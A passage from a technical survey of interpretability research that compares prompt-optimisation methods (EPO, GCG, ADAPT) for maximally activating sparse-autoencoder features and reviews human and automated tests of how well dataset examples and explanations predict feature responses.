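Under the exponential law from earlier, a corpus of 500 million tokens would raise the expected maximum over the Gemma baseline by 52% for a feature active on one token in a thousand, and would more than double it for a feature active on one token in 100,000. So even when the search reaches an activation ratio of 1.5, or 2 for a rare feature, a longer scan of real text might have found an equally strong example.

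### EPO with help from other language models

*ContextBench* contains 102 features from Gemma 2 2B and 103 from Llama 3.1 8B, all from the middle and later layers. The researchers picked interesting features by hand that varied in density, vocabulary diversity and locality. Density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. Vocabulary diversity is how many different tokens activate it. Locality is whether it activates on a single token or across a whole passage, as a French-detecting feature does.

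EPO ran three times for each feature, starting from random web text, with prompts of 36 tokens, a population of eight and 150 iterations. The tests also covered two extensions meant to solve the "ejemplo" problem, where changing one token at a time can't reach a combination of tokens that only works as a whole.

Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist sends EPO's current prompts, ranked by activation, to the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o identifies what the strong prompts have in common and writes new ones. Some are grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, and others test different hypotheses about the feature. The new prompts join the population, and EPO continues swapping tokens. GPT-4o receives neither the feature's label nor any dataset examples.

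Every 15 iterations, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of a prompt's tokens with the highest activations, plus each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, then replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, about 16 tokens stay and LLaDA rewrites about 20 together.

The researchers compared these methods with GCG, with the dataset examples and with GPT-4o working alone. In that last condition, GPT-4o did see the label and the top examples, and wrote sentences meant to activate the feature. All the figures below count only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9:

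| Method | Beats the best dataset example | Beats plain EPO | Average activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | – | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 57.0% | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 60.0% | 3.79 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 6.3% | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | 2.7% | 0.45 |

GPT-4o read the same examples a human would read and wrote more text like them, but its text usually activated the feature less strongly than the examples did. Imitating the examples therefore isn't enough to find the upper part of the activation range, at least for GPT-4o.

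These percentages probably cover only half the benchmark. The appendix of *ContextBench* reports results for only the 102 Gemma features, yet its win rates are the same, except that EPO's rate against the dataset is 95.9%. That rate corresponds to 94 of 98 features, and GPT-4o's 17.3% corresponds to 13 of 75.

### What the cross-entropy filter lets through

The comparison includes only 75 features for GPT-4o because its sentences often fail the cross-entropy filter. The lower limit of 3 is meant to remove repetitive text, but it also removes ordinary, predictable text. If cross-entropy is normally distributed with the mean of 3.7 and standard deviation of 1.1 that Thompson and colleagues measured in The Pile, about a quarter of real passages fall below 3. In *ContextBench*, 21% of the dataset examples and 57% of GPT-4o's sentences lie outside the permitted range. GPT-4o's excluded sentences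 had an average activation ratio of 0.85, against 0.45 for those that passed, although a few extreme values affect this comparison. The filter therefore seems to understate GPT-4o's performance.

The upper cross-entropy limit of 9 is generous: it corresponds to choosing among about 8,100 equally likely tokens at every step, compared with about 400 for the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used. EPO's 95% win rate therefore doesn't mean that it beats real text with text people might plausibly write. In the earlier tests on random directions, EPO's advantage over the dataset disappeared below a cross-entropy of 6, and *ContextBench* gives no win rates for that stricter limit. The two results are compatible, but they don't establish whether SAE features behave like random directions here.

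The average ratios also depend on a recorded dataset maximum that doesn't match a second measurement for at least some features. When remeasured, the dataset examples had activations from −1.77 to 35.38 times the recorded maximum, though none should exceed it. A maximum that is too low inflates every method's ratio on that feature. It doesn't change which method wins, because every method's activation is divided by the same maximum, so the win rates are better evidence than the average ratios.

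The exponential law implies that real text would need about 900 trillion tokens to reach a ratio of 3.11 for a feature active on one token in a thousand, but only about 54 billion for a feature active on one token in 100,000. So if the average ratio is roughly right, more data could close the gap for the rarest features but not for common ones.

### Celebrities and the number 1

*ContextBench* describes a feature whose top dataset examples suggest that it responds mainly to recent celebrities. EPO and its extensions produced text mentioning famous people from the past that activated the feature more strongly. A label such as "current celebrities" would therefore be too narrow, and the dataset examples missed both the feature's higher activations and some of the kinds of people it responds to.

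This doesn't explain why a list drawn from millions of tokens would miss people from the past, since those tokens surely mention many of them. If an ordinary sentence about one of them activated the feature that strongly, such sentences should already be among the top examples. Perhaps only certain names work and the sample lacks them, or perhaps the optimised prompts add something else, such as several names in a row. Testing the same names in plain sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

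The second feature mostly fires on the number "1". Its automatic label on Neuronpedia is misleading, and GPT-4o, given that label, wrote sentences that hardly activated the feature. EPO, which used no label, found inputs that activated it strongly. This is weaker evidence against the dataset examples, because the error may come from the model that wrote the label. Automatic labels can vary widely. For one feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists three: terms related to licensing and copyright, arrow symbols or time codes, and "in spite of".

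Vocabulary diversity had the largest effect on how strongly EPO could activate a feature. Ratios were lowest for features that respond to a single word and highest for those that respond to many related concepts, whereas the dataset examples and GPT-4o gained little from diversity. A plausible reason is that EPO can combine more related words than a writer would normally put in one sentence. This helps with a feature for joyful moods, which responds to many words, but a search on a feature for "off" can add little once that word is in the prompt.

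### ADAPT and beam search

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT because they found that GCG's results depended heavily on the starting prompt. ADAPT takes its starting prompts from a version of BEAST, a method other researchers developed to attack chatbots.

BEAST searches for prompts without using gradients. It keeps a set of partial prompts, called a beam, and extends each one with tokens that are likely to come next under the language model. It measures the activation of every extended prompt, keeps the best and repeats. This study used a beam of 128 prompts and 32 extensions per prompt, so BEAST tested 4,096 candidates per step and about 41,000 in total by the time the prompts were ten tokens long.

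Adding tokens only at the end causes trouble here because Cardoso and colleagues read the activation at the last token. If a feature fires only on "foo", the search has to add another "foo" at every step to keep the activation high, and ends with "foo foo foo". A better prompt might have one "foo" and more suitable words before it. ADAPT's beam search therefore also inserts tokens in the middle. The whole procedure is:

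1. Run the beam search in three separate groups and keep the best prompts from each, whatever their length.
2. At each of 25 iterations, choose at random between two ways of making candidates: swaps from GCG's gradient shortlist, and replacements or insertions that the language model considers likely at that position.
3. Keep the best two prompts in every group. Give the remaining places to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, with a limit on how many places one group can take.
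4. Return the prompt with the highest activation.

The separate groups keep weaker prompts in the search for longer. In an ordinary search, a prompt with an activation of 5 soon replaces one with an activation of 3, even if a few swaps would raise the weaker prompt's activation to 12.

ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, but it grows during the search. A candidate with activation $a$ and cross-entropy $C$ gets the score

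$$a - \lambda_t \max(0,\, C - \tau), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{3}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

where $t$ is the iteration, $\tau$ is a cross-entropy below which there is no penalty, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the iteration at which the penalty rises fastest, and $s$ sets how fast it rises. The weight $\lambda_t$ starts low, so the early search can pass through odd text, and then approaches 3.

### Results on 486 features

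Cardoso and colleagues sampled 81 features from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25, and covered different levels of density, diversity and locality. They scored each optimised prompt by its activation ratio and its activation rank, which is the prompt's place among the feature's top 15 dataset examples after removing duplicates. A prompt at rank 1 activates the feature more strongly than all 15 examples, and a prompt at rank 16 activates it more strongly than none of them.

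The rank is less sensitive than the ratio to a single extreme example. Suppose the dataset maximum is 40 and the other 14 examples lie between 18 and 20. A prompt with an activation of 25 has a ratio of 0.63 but a rank of 2. Some of the paper's analyses count roughly the top five ranks as a success, so a successful prompt may fall short of the dataset maximum.

For each pair of methods, the table gives the share of features on which one reached a higher activation than the other:

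| Pair | First method higher | Second method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% | 49.8% |

ADAPT's average ratio was the highest or tied for highest at every layer. GCG was the best of the older methods in the first layers but got worse with depth, and BEAST did better than GCG in the last layers. The strongest dataset activations are also much higher in later layers, so optimised text has to reach a higher activation there to match them. To study difficult features, Cardoso and colleagues drew 50 from the last three of the six layers, favouring those where GCG stayed furthest below the dataset maximum.

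### Why the searches get stuck

Cardoso and colleagues tested how well GCG's gradient predicts which token swaps will raise a feature's activation, using 50 features from all six layers. They made new swaps in prompts from earlier GCG runs, drawing half the replacements from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens and half from tokens with high probability under the language model. They then looked at the gradient ranks of the swaps that raised the activation.

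Among the gradient's top 1,024 swaps, a higher rank barely raised the chance of an improvement, but the improvements near the top were larger. Many of the useful swaps from the model's own predictions had middling gradient ranks, and some ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary. Those were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seems to undervalue consistently. A search that relies on the gradient alone will rarely try them.

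The outcome also varies between runs. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on the difficult features three times from one prompt written by a language model and three times from one made of random tokens. Among runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activation was 0.20 times the dataset maximum. The language model's prompt gave better results in 62% of comparisons.

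Cardoso and colleagues tested whether adding a fluency penalty to GCG would help by steering the search away from dead ends in meaningless text. They tried weights from 0.3 to 9 and found that higher weights lowered the activations. This isn't direct evidence against ADAPT's penalty, which is weak early in the search.

### What human raters recognised

Three raters, including one author, judged prompts for 60 features: the 50 difficult ones and ten more for which the ratio exceeded 1. For each feature, they saw a description the authors had written, the top dataset examples, and one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT, in random order. They gave a 1 if they saw no pattern, a 3 if they could understand the pattern only with the description and examples, and a 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale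 where 1 is perfect.

Raters scored ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than GCG's, and the fluency penalty made no clear difference. For GCG, activation ratio correlated with rating at 0.645, and raters could interpret nearly all the prompts with a ratio above 1. Prompts that strongly activated a feature were therefore usually meaningful, even without a fluency constraint.

The high ratings for the strongest prompts suggest that these mostly show the same kind of input as the dataset examples, only with a higher activation. A prompt in which the pattern was clear but differed from the examples, for instance because it was in another language, could get at most 4, and one that showed an entirely new kind of input might get 1, because the raters were looking for the pattern they had been reading about. For these features, the examples therefore seem to cover the kinds of input better than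 the range of activation strengths. The ratings can't show how often a low-rated prompt contained a real but unfamiliar kind of input.

In later work, *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) used EPO to find prompts that push a model away from unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. One of its targets is a direction built from several SAE features, each weighted by how much more active it is on examples of the behaviour. With a population of 100 and 1,000 iterations, the prompts with the strongest effects were less readable than those in earlier work, and were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. Starting the search from a short phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect.

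The difference from the ADAPT ratings may arise because a single SAE feature often has one recognisable pattern for the search to find, whereas fragments of many patterns can together raise a weighted sum of features. Saini and colleagues also chose prompts by their effect on behaviour, which isn't the same as activation.

### Why EPO wins in one study and loses in the other

EPO beats dataset examples on 95% of features in *ContextBench*, but does poorly in the tests by Cardoso and colleagues. These results are partly compatible, because the table for ADAPT compares EPO with other search methods, and EPO could beat the dataset on most features and still lose to every other method. The results do conflict on EPO and GCG, since EPO beats GCG on 92.4% of features in *ContextBench*, but GCG beats EPO on 63.2% in the other study.

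The two studies used quite different settings:

| | *ContextBench* | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Picked by hand, later layers | Sampled from six layers, early to late |
| Prompt length for EPO | 36 tokens | 8 to 15 tokens |
| EPO: starts × iterations × prompts | 3 × 150 × 8 = 3,600 | 1 × 50 × 6 = 300 |
| GCG: starts × iterations × prompts | 3 × 150 × 1 = 450 | 1 × 50 × 6 = 300 |
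| Where they read the activation | Strongest token | Last token |
| Permitted cross-entropy | 3 to 9 | Any |

The main reason is probably how many candidates each method tested. Assuming every prompt gets the same number of candidates, EPO tested eight times as many as GCG in *ContextBench*, but the same number in the other study. Cardoso and colleagues point out that EPO's six prompts soon become minor variations of one another, ranging from more fluent to more strongly activating, whereas GCG's six develop independently. With equal budgets, GCG in effect gets six attempts and EPO one. EPO's budget was also twelve times as large in *ContextBench* as in the ADAPT tests, which helps to explain why it did so well against the dataset.

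Reading the activation at the last token makes the search harder than using the token with the strongest activation. If a feature fires on only one word, a swap that introduces the word at any position succeeds under the strongest-token measure, but under the last-token measure the word must also land in the last position. A random swap in a ten-token prompt changes that position one time in ten. Longer prompts help because they leave room for more context and, if the strongest token is used, more positions at which the feature might fire.

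The ranking in *ContextBench* reversed when the researchers changed the target from the strongest token's activation to the average activation over the whole prompt. GCG then beat EPO on 68.4% of features. EPO's win rate against the dataset examples fell to 67.3%, and EPO-Inpainting's fell to 50.0%.

The cross-entropy filter also favours EPO, since only 124 of GCG's 306 outputs pass it, but it can't be the whole explanation. Without the filter, EPO's average ratio in *ContextBench* is still 3.33, against 2.18 for GCG, even though EPO's average includes the weaker prompts it keeps for their fluency.

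The effect of the choice of features is harder to assess. GCG performed poorly on later layers, and *ContextBench* draws only on layers from the middle onwards, which may have worsened GCG's results. But EPO uses the same gradient, so its results should have been worse too. On the other hand, people who look for interesting features may pick those with a clear pattern, which is probably easier for any search to find. Running EPO with both budgets on the same features would separate these explanations better than comparing the two papers.

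### Failed searches and true ceilings

An activation ratio below 1 usually means that the search failed, since the dataset contains an input that activates the feature more strongly. The exception would be a feature that needs a long passage to become fully active. A dataset example can have over a hundred tokens of context before the token that activates the feature, but ADAPT's prompts have ten tokens in all, so perhaps no ten-token prompt can reach the dataset maximum.

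A simple test is to cut the top dataset example to its last ten tokens and measure the feature's activation again. If the activation drops from 40 to 22, a search that reached 21 may have done about as well as it could. If it stays at 40, the search missed a ten-token text that activates the feature much more strongly.

A ratio above 1 is only a lower bound on how far the dataset examples fall short. ADAPT was the best method overall, but GCG reached a higher activation on 29.6% of features, so ADAPT's result was below the true maximum on at least those features. Taking the best result from all four methods for each feature would give a better lower bound than any single method.

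If different search methods keep reaching the same activation from different starting points, that activation is more likely to be the feature's true maximum. This is most likely for a feature that responds to a single word, because there is little to combine. Even then, the searches may all miss the same tokens, such as punctuation whose effect the gradient underestimates.

The same difficulty arises when a search tries to activate two features at the same token. A dataset is of little help here. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in a thousand, both are active on about one token in a million, or five tokens in the whole Gemma baseline. Cardoso and colleagues instead searched for text that maximised

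$$\left(f_i^{0.1} + f_j^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two activations. A plain sum would give 20 for activations of 10 and 10, and also for 20 and 0. This formula gives 10,240 for the balanced pair, about 5,000 for 19 and 1, and only 20 for 20 and 0, so the search has a strong reason to activate both. For a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

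Attempts to activate some pairs of features together failed, and Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the features' patterns may exclude each other, for example when each feature fires on a different single word. But a failed attempt doesn't show that a pair is impossible. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-2, the researchers spent a few minutes trying to write a sentence by hand that activated the legalisation feature and a Wonder Woman feature on the same token, without success. EPO found a text that did so after they made the fluency penalty very small, although neither feature reached its own maximum.

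## Whether examples let people and models predict a feature's response

The people who rated ADAPT's prompts looked for patterns they could recognise. This is a weak test of understanding, because annotators also found patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT. A stricter test is to show someone a set of examples and ask them to predict how the feature responds to an input outside the set. Someone who usually predicts correctly has learned something true about the feature, even if they can't put it into words.

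Some of these tests are easier to pass by guessing than others. Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses at random. If guessing gives an accuracy of $c$ and the measured accuracy is $a$, the share of questions to which the participant knows the answer is

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

With two options, an accuracy of 80% gives a $k$ of 60%. Real participants don't always either know the answer or guess blindly, but $k$ makes tests with different numbers of options roughly comparable.

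### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could use example images to predict how features in GoogLeNet respond. They defined a feature as a channel's mean response over the whole image. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or optimised images made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

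In the first experiment, ten people who knew about image networks answered questions on 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with optimised images, which correspond to a $k$ of 84% and 64%. They were also more confident with photographs, and on average 3.7 seconds faster. Without any references, their accuracy was close to chance (50%).

The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and covered 80 channels. With one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and about 65% for an optimised image. With all eighteen references, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for optimised images, so adding examples helped much more when they were photographs. The experts did no better than the others, and choosing channels that looked easy to interpret made little difference.

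Borowski and colleagues intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the optimised images to beat. The result favours dataset examples, but the test was designed to produce the best possible performance. Each pair contained a strongly activating photograph, ranked between 91st and 110th among 50,000, and one of the 20 that activated the channel least.

Some participants also reported that the weakly activating references were a crucial clue. If they recognised which photograph activated the channel weakly, they could choose the other one without knowing why it activated the channel. An ordinary list of top-activating examples doesn't include these weak references.

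### Why a stronger input can be less informative

The optimised images almost always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. The photographs therefore covered the range of activation strengths poorly, but they were the better guide to how the channels would respond.

One likely reason is that the questions were about photographs. An optimised image repeats and combines patterns, and a photograph with a tenth of its activation may contain only one of them, in one corner, as part of an ordinary object. Participants shown an optimised image have to work out which parts of it could occur in a photograph and what they would look like there, which a reference photograph already shows.

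Borowski and colleagues also stopped the optimisation early, when the images activated the channels about as strongly as the photographs did. These images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Two inputs can therefore produce the same activation but differ greatly in how much a person can learn from them.

The photographs may also seem to have had an unfair advantage, because the references and the questions came from the same dataset and the same end of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability research is mainly concerned with how networks behave on natural inputs. This is a good answer if the goal is to label features, but a weaker one if the goal is to build a monitor that must withstand hostile users. A test for such a monitor would also ask people to predict responses to strange images, and photographs might be the less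 helpful references there.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image disappears

Olah and colleagues argue that optimised images isolate what causes a feature to activate. If they are right, someone who has seen the optimised image in the example of the horses behind fences should be able to predict that covering the fence lowers the activation and covering the horse doesn't.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) also used GoogLeNet to test this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel patch covering part of it. One copy had the patch where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked which copy activated the unit more.

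The researchers tested 50 crowd workers with each of five kinds of reference, on units from nine layers. They also calculated how well simple strategies would do without any references:

| Reference images or strategy | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixtures of the two, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| Strategy: keep the main object visible | 63% |
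| Strategy: keep the more varied region visible | 63% |

People did significantly better with every kind of reference than with none, but the differences between the kinds were not significant. Someone who knew nothing about the unit and chose the copy with the main object visible would have scored within about four percentage points of people who had studied nine examples. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

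In terms of $k$, participants knew the answer in about a third of cases with references and a fifth without. This is far below the 84% for choosing between photographs, although both tests used photographs from the top of the activation range. A person can therefore recognise which pictures a feature responds to without knowing which part of a picture matters. In the horse example, someone who labelled the feature "horses" would choose the right photographs in the first test but give the wrong answer in the second.

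The task itself may cause some of the errors. A patch of fixed size can cover both a fence and part of a horse, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. The examples may therefore contain causal information despite the low scores, but the scores are still evidence against the claim that optimised images convey much more of it than photographs do.

### Questions from below the top

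Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first test to nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed all their quality checks. With photographs as references, the workers were about 80% accurate for every network, compared with 50% by chance. Optimised images were less helpful for every network they were tried on, and none of the newer or larger networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

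For two of the networks, the researchers made the questions harder by keeping the same references but taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With optimised images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the top were not necessarily easy to predict lower in the range.

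In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, about 12,800 have activations above the 99th percentile. The nine references come from the extreme end of that group.

The river feature from earlier shows that a test with extreme inputs can overstate how well a label predicts a feature's response. When a reader has to pick the stronger of two inputs, one from the very top of the range and one from the very bottom, the label "rivers" gives the right answer every time. If the stronger input instead comes from the middle of the range, where half the inputs are about rivers and half about chess, the reader knows the answer for rivers but has to guess for chess, so accuracy falls to 75%. If all the inputs in the middle are about chess, it falls to 50%.

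Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder questions were unfair because they might test a different kind of behaviour from the one the references show. They expected the behaviour to be similar throughout because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But a distribution with a single peak can still include several kinds of input. For example, if a feature's activations are around 8 for rivers and around 6 for chess, each with a standard deviation of 2, the combined distribution has only one peak.

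The drop could also have other causes. For example, a photograph with a lower activation may contain the same pattern in a smaller or less typical form, which makes it harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, people who have seen only the top examples are much worse at predicting responses to photographs with slightly lower activations.

### Explanations and their two kinds of error

Such tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per feature, testing the SAE with 34 million entries would cost about $120 million. Most later work therefore uses language models instead of people to read the examples.

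Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023. A language model reads text that activates a neuron and writes a short explanation, such as "names of rivers". Another model then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new text. This second step is called simulation, and the explanation's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations.

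Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that simulation requires a lot of computation and a capable model. Later methods give the model simpler tasks. In detection, it only decides whether a passage activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, it decides whether the feature is active on a highlighted token.

An explanation of a feature can produce false positives, which are inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, and false negatives, which activate the feature but don't fit the explanation. Whether a test finds these errors depends on the texts it uses.

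Suppose a feature responds to rivers and, more weakly, to chess, but not to lakes. One model explains it as "rivers" and another as "bodies of water". Each test below has ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, and a perfect reader follows the explanation:

| Texts that activate the feature | Texts that don't | Accuracy of "rivers" | Accuracy of "bodies of water" |
|---|---|---|---|
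| Ten top examples, all rivers | Ten random texts | 100% | 100% |
| Six on rivers and four on chess, from the whole range | Ten random texts | 80% | 80% |
| Ten top examples, all rivers | Ten texts about lakes | 100% | 50% |

Bills and colleagues scored explanations on top-activating and random text, as in the first row. This text reveals neither error, because the top examples contain no chess and random text rarely mentions a lake. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* took examples from different quantiles of the activation range, as in the second row, which reveals false negatives. Finding false positives requires near misses, which are usually too rare to find by random sampling.

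A language model can write near misses on request. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested neuron explanations for both kinds of error, partly by generating new text from an explanation and checking whether the neuron responded. For example, if the explanation is "bodies of water" but the feature doesn't respond to lakes, many of the generated texts will be about lakes and won't activate it.

However, as with the "stop" feature earlier, text written from a label can't reveal a false negative. Explanations that are too narrow can also score well on this test. "The Thames in London" would get a perfect score if the feature always responds to the Thames, even though it leaves out every other river and chess.

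### How often a feature responds to similar text

When generated text fails to activate a feature, the explanation may be at fault, or the feature may respond to only some of the inputs that seem to belong to it. To separate these possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the explanation. They measured feature sensitivity, the share of new texts resembling a feature's examples that also activate it, in four steps:

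1. Search two million tokens of text for passages that activate the feature. Collect 15 examples, ten with the highest activations and five drawn at random with a preference for stronger ones. Keep the active token and ten tokens on either side.
2. Give the examples to GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the active tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that share what the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
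3. Run ten of these texts through the network and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of texts on which the feature is active at all.

In early trials, adding an automatically written description of the feature made the generated text less likely to activate it. Tian and colleagues think the descriptions were sometimes too general (the "bodies of water" problem).

They applied the method to SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, depending on how many features are active at once, and from 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million features. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in smaller SAEs of seven different designs, including one intended to avoid the problems of large SAEs. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs that allow more features to be active on each token.

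The decline with width might be partly due to feature absorption. When an SAE has both a general feature and a more specific one, training can favour using only the specific one where both apply. A mathematics feature may then not respond to algebra because an algebra feature responds instead. Wider SAEs have room for more specific features, so they can have more of these gaps. Someone who reads the mathematics feature's examples sees geometry and statistics, and has no reason to expect that the feature fails to respond to algebra.

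Features with high interpretability scores can also have these gaps. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had one of 0.2 or less. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some low values are due to chance. If all 1,347 features responded to 80% of suitable texts, about 44 would be expected to score 0.5 or less, but only about 0.1 would be expected to score 0.2 or less. Chance therefore can't explain the 23 lowest values, unless the ten texts for a feature tend to fail together. This is possible because a single request produces all ten.

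### Whether the generated texts are really similar

A low sensitivity means little if the generated texts don't resemble the feature's examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare new texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the new texts came from. The check used only features with high interpretability scores. The 102 cases were 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 real examples that did activate it, and 16 texts generated for other features.

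The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real texts, and they rated only one failed text as unrelated. They rated all the texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated, so they were paying attention. Because the sample is small, the difference between 79% and 83% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The ratings therefore rule out a large fault in the generated texts but not a moderate one.

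GPT-4.1-mini did not simply copy the examples. When a generated text was paired with an example, only 3.1% of pairs shared a run of five or more tokens, compared with 3.7% when two real examples were paired.

A feature may respond differently to two texts that people can't tell apart, because it depends on something they overlook, such as a particular sentence structure or a space before a word. The feature is still responding to its own concept, which the readers have misunderstood. But the examples don't let readers predict when the feature will be active, just as if it had failed to respond to its concept.

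The position of the relevant word explains some of the failures. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and failures were more common when little text came before it. A lack of preceding text may explain three of the eight cases in which a feature had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of zero.

### Features missing from the sensitivity results

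Before the test, Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens. They also excluded features that were inactive on more than 10% of their own examples after those examples had been cut to about 21 tokens. Together, the two rules removed about half the features in the narrower SAEs and 79% in the widest ones.

The published counts suggest that most of the excluded features failed the second rule. People often label features by reading short excerpts like these. If the excerpt alone doesn't activate the feature, part of the cause lies in text the reader can't see. Because of the exclusions, the average sensitivity of about 0.86 applies to only about a fifth of the features in the widest SAEs. The rest may be harder to predict from short examples.

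The averages also don't measure how features respond to kinds of input missing from the examples, because GPT-4.1-mini was told not to introduce any variation that the examples lacked. A feature that responds to both rivers and chess can get a sensitivity of 1 even if all 15 of its examples are about rivers. The averages don't measure activation strength either, since a text that barely activates the feature counts as much as one that activates it to its maximum.

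### Finding the odd one out

Another way to avoid explanations is to ask a reader to sort examples. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the reader sees five short texts with some tokens highlighted and has to find the intruder, the one text that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it and come from the same decile of its activations. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time ($k$ = 55%), or 78% ($k$ = 73%) when the examples came from the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 correlated with theirs at 0.83, so models can do most of this testing, although their scores tended to be slightly lower than people's.

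Accuracy in the intruder test was up to 20 percentage points lower for weak activations but stayed well above chance. It fell less than in the image experiments, perhaps because the intruder test shows examples from the same activation level as the question, while the image tests always took their references from the strongest activations. The two sets of experiments also differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives some support to showing readers examples from the whole activation range.

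A variant of the test measures how similar texts from different activation levels are. All five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile. If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, the odd one out would be hard to find. When four texts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, found the odd one 51% of the time. When four came from the lowest and one from the highest, it found the odd one only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

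This asymmetry may arise because strong examples resemble each other, so a weak one stands out among them. Weak examples vary more, and a strong one placed among them may be the clearest instance of what they share, which would make it look like the least likely intruder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both binary and limited to a single meaning, because strong and weak examples would then look alike.

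### What the intruder test can miss

A feature with two unrelated meanings can still get a high score. Suppose half the texts in a decile are about rivers and half about chess, and the intruder is about cooking. With four random examples, the possible groups are:

| Rivers and chess among the four examples | Probability | A perfect reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 12.5% | 100% |
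| Two of each | 37.5% | 100% |
| Three of one and one of the other | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, two texts are each unlike all the others, and the reader has to guess which is the intruder. The overall accuracy is 75%, which Paulo and Belrose would count as fairly interpretable. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell active from inactive examples, even if no single phrase describes all the active ones. But someone who sees only the score wouldn't know that the feature has two meanings.

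The test also has few near misses, because the intruders come from texts that activate other features and are usually about something quite different. A feature that responds to only half of all texts about rivers could therefore pass easily, since the other half would seldom appear as intruders. Measuring feature sensitivity would show that the feature misses those texts.

Paulo and Belrose also propose a cheaper score that needs only a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. For a new text $q$ that activates the feature, they calculate

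$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

where $e_i^+$ are vectors for other texts that activate the feature and $e_i^-$ are vectors for texts that don't. A positive value means that $q$ is closer to the active examples. They do the reverse for an inactive text and combine the results into a measure of how well the two groups separate. After additional training of the embedding model on highlighted text, the scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.78. Without this training, the correlation was only 0.42. Detection, one of the explanation-based methods, reached 0.48 on the same features and fuzzing 0.77, so the ranking of features depends considerably on the scoring method.

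### Training explanations on the feature's response

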